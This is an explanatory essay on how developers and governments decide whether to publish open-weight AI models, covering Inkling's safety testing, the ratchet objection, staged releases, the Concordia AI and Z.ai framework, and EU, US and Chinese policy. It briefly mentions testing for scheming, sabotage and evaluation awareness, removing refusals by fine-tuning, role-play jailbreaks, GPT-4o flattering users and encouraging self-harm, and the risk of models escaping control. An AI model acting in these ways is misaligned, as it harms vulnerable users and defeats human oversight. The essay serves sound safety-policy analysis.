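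The company's own tests had three parts. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered misuse more broadly, with direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model acted through software tools. In the third, testers paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in text, images and audio and across 17 languages. Such pairs can show whether a model refuses harmless requests just because they sound dangerous. The results in all three parts were similar to those of other open models.

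Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being under evaluation.

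According to the company, the outside testers found no meaningful added risk.

Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned the models to estimate the worst they could do. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions with their refusals suppressed, meant to show what the models could do without safeguards. From all this evidence, the company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models, and it published the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

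The company tested much more than most developers of open models have reported. But the model card gives no scores for the versions without refusals, so readers cannot judge how dangerous those were or how close the decision was. Suppressing refusals also only reveals abilities a model already has. An attacker with good data could add more through training, as OpenAI tried to do when testing gpt-oss.

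The safety scores in the model card are for the released version. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a test of how models handle harmful requests, Inkling scored 78.0 percent, the highest of the six open models listed and far above DeepSeek V4 Pro's 36.0. That score is useful to a company building a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of how safe an altered copy would be. According to the card, Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, and developers should add filters and not rely on refusals alone.

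Training data played almost no visible part in the decision. The card says only that data processing "may include" filtering for safety, among other purposes. Willison found the card much shorter than those of other American laboratories, and the accompanying document on training data even shorter and almost devoid of interesting information. Thinking Machines may have chosen its data carefully, but outsiders cannot tell. The company justified the release by pointing to the dangers of models that were already public, so a badly trained model of the same ability could have been released on the same grounds.

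Inkling-Small shows why the assessment should include how easy a model is to run. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives it 40 points on a general index of ability, against 41 for Inkling. In compressed form it can run on one high-end AI chip, whereas Inkling needs four. If the assessment compared only ability, the smaller model would seem to add nothing new, even though many more people could afford to run it.

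### The ratchet objection

The open-baseline rule lets a developer publish any model that is not measurably more dangerous than the best open model, so each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model can do 20 of 100 dangerous test tasks. A model that can do 23 tasks would pass, because a difference of three could easily be luck. That model would then become the baseline, so a model that can do 26 tasks would also pass. After 20 such releases, the best open model could do 80 tasks, although the rule would have blocked a jump from 20 to 80 in one release. Tse and colleagues give the same warning.

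The problem lies in what the rule limits. If mᵢ is the risk added by release i, the rule requires each mᵢ to be smaller than some amount ε, but n releases can still add almost n × ε between them. A cumulative rule would instead require

m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ ≤ B

where B is the most that all the releases together may add to the risk at a fixed starting date. In practice, a developer would compare its new model with the open models of, say, January 2026, and not with last month's.

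Under the cumulative rule, once other companies have used up B, a developer may not publish even a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. Withholding that model would protect nobody, which is the best argument for comparing a release with what is currently available. The argument is strong for any single release, but the ratchet results from many companies acting separately, so no developer can stop it alone. Someone would have to keep a shared account of the risk and persuade companies in several countries to respect it.

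The baseline can also rise without increasing the danger. If software companies repair their products faster each year, a model that could do 80 tasks in 2028 might cause less harm than one that could do 40 today. The objection is therefore more serious for biological weapons, where defences take years, than for many kinds of hacking.

Open releases also raise the baseline more directly, because developers learn from one another's models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Assessors who treat those models only as a standard of comparison miss that they also help developers build the next one.

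### A fixed limit for altered copies

A fixed limit on risk does not loosen when a competitor releases a model. OpenAI came close to using one for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, which was below the company's "High" level, but they also considered rival open models. METR (2025) reviewed the method for OpenAI but did not evaluate whether the company should release the weights. Outside experts can check whether a test was sound without agreeing on how much danger is acceptable.

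Training quality matters most under this rule. Filtering a model's training data could determine whether it passes, if the model still can't help with a biological weapon after a serious attempt to retrain it. Training the model to refuse such requests would help very little if an attacker could remove the refusals in an afternoon.

An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, instead treats a model's readiness to comply with requests as the critical variable, within the limits of its ability. One reason is that developers can test and improve guardrails from one release to the next. The article also questions whether developers should release a model that has dangerous abilities but no robust guardrails. This standard is reasonable for a hosted model. An open model's guardrails would also have to survive deliberate retraining to count as robust, and the tests of altered models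 described earlier suggest that few would.

Showing that a model is below the limit is difficult. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic admitted that month that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Regulators who demanded proof of safety would probably block every strong open model, but if they required only that tests find no danger, a developer could pass by running poor tests.

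Zhang's proposal would make bad testing easier to detect. Before testing, developers would write down which attackers they have in mind, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. They would describe each attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

These choices can decide whether a model passes. A model might be able to do 10 percent of a set of dangerous tasks as released, 30 percent after $1,000 of further training and 60 percent after $100,000. If the limit is 50 percent, the model passes if the developer assumes a hobbyist with $1,000 but fails if it assumes an organised group with $100,000. Stating the budget in advance would stop the developer from choosing the smaller budget after seeing the scores.

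One profile is not enough for an open release, however. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of a model developer. The strongest group can share its altered copy with all the others, so a test has to combine the skill and money of whoever might alter the model with the much larger number of people who might use the result.

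A fixed limit can also become outdated. Testers can use only the methods they know, and a cheaper way to retrain models may appear a year after release. Developers would need to leave a margin for such improvements, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate it.

### Widening access in stages

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a choice between open and closed models. Staged access is one practical alternative. A developer might first give the model to vetted testers, then offer it through an interface, then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's machines, and only then publish the weights.

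The earlier stages are useful because the developer can still reverse its decision. In April 2025, as Casper and colleagues recount, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

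Thinking Machines took this approach with its next generation of models. According to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company offered the new model through its own fine-tuning service on 5 November but kept the weights closed. It planned to publish them the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. Until then, customers could fine-tune the model, but the company could still stop them.

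A week is very little time to learn how people misuse a model, and a company that announces the release date before it finishes testing makes it harder to act on a bad result. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 seems to have achieved little. A staged release helps only if the developer would stop or retrain the model after seeing certain results, and that commitment is more credible if the developer publishes in advance which results would lead it to do so.

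Hosted stages also provide little evidence about private misuse, because criminals who know that a company is watching may wait for the weights. Staged access therefore cannot replace a limit on what the altered model may do, but it gives the developer time to test against that limit and defenders time to prepare.

Thinking Machines Lab wants to use this time to help defenders. At each step, it would choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports, and a model that is too risky to publish today could be published after defences improve. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits. One suggested project would test whether fine-tuning can improve defensive skills, such as detecting and sorting attacks, much more than it improves exploit writing. If it can, better training could raise the benefit of a release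 more than the danger, although attackers could still train the model for offence themselves.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with Z.ai. The framework combines several of the rules and is the most detailed attempt so far to turn these ideas into a procedure.

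The framework's basic requirement is that developers set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They should judge a model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it, then weigh three sources of exposure (where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it can do) against society's capacity to withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish in one year and acceptable in another. The framework leaves how much lower the thresholds should be to a "holistic judgment", so two developers could follow it conscientiously and reach opposite decisions.

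Before training, developers should choose their data with the eventual release in mind and estimate how much more dangerous the model will be without its safeguards. Before release, they should attack the model with methods such as fine-tuning it, editing its weights and merging it with other models, and give auditors full access to the weights. They should also compare it with tools that are already available. If they change the training data, the post-training or the way the model uses tools, they should repeat the relevant tests.

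The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone uncensors the model or retrains it maliciously, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with protective measures, such as vetting users or hosting the model behind an interface. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release.

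Tse and colleagues favour data filtering, but they require developers to report wider uncertainty for open models because the usual tests can make safeguards look stronger than they are. Good training can therefore move a model towards the green zone only to the extent that its effects survive an attack.

The yellow zone is the weakest part of the scheme because its protective measures mostly depend on someone controlling access, which is no longer possible once the weights are published. A yellow-zone model should therefore remain restricted until new evidence moves it into the green zone. Yet Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published after staged tests, as an example of good practice. Z.ai helped write the framework, so it was partly judging its own release.

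The framework also leaves out the risk of a model escaping human control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows that publishing weights increases it. This may not be cautious enough, since nobody can shut down every copy of an open model that misbehaves.

### Law and policy in the EU, the US and China

The European Union's AI Act exempts most open general-purpose models from some documentation duties. To qualify, a company must publish the model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and information on its architecture and use. The company must still publish a summary of the training content. Thinking Machines' *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) is one such summary, and records that Inkling entered the EU market on the day of its release.

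The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models, open or closed, must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Because the presumption depends only on the amount of computation, a developer who filters training data carefully starts with the same duties as one who uses as much computation but filters carelessly. Filtering can help a developer show that it has reduced the risk. The Act does not set a fixed danger level above which publication is illegal.

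The EU AI Act is also poorly suited to dealing with altered copies of models. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes legally responsible as its provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a rough threshold for this of one third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission may require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the provider cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

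US federal policy is closer to allowing publication by default. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open weights on the evidence then available, but to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured openness more, leaving the decision to developers and promising a supportive environment for open models. Zhang notes that the NTIA and the UK's AI Security Institute both recognised restricting the release of frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there was no clear way to decide when to use it. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk but does not limit what they may publish.

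The government's tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were the kind of monitoring the 2024 report had recommended. But both models came from Chinese companies, so an American publication rule could not have prevented either release. The government has acted more forcefully against a closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5.

China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights but has not done so. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that this does not mean it endorses open release unconditionally. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for ensuring "security and controllability". A Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security. Webster believes officials have not decided how to balance the two.

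Open releases benefit China by putting its technology into products around the world, attracting investors and talent to its start-ups, and undercutting expensive American models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead China to ban them, since the state already monitors its internet closely and the best models need costly hardware. Webster finds a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible reason for a ban.

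China's proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, from October 2026, point toward release rules of this kind. Their effect would depend largely on whether officials treat a public download as an export and a general programming model as a hacking tool. If they did both, a company like Moonshot would have to remove far more hacking ability than it removed from K3.1 Pro, or keep the weights in China.
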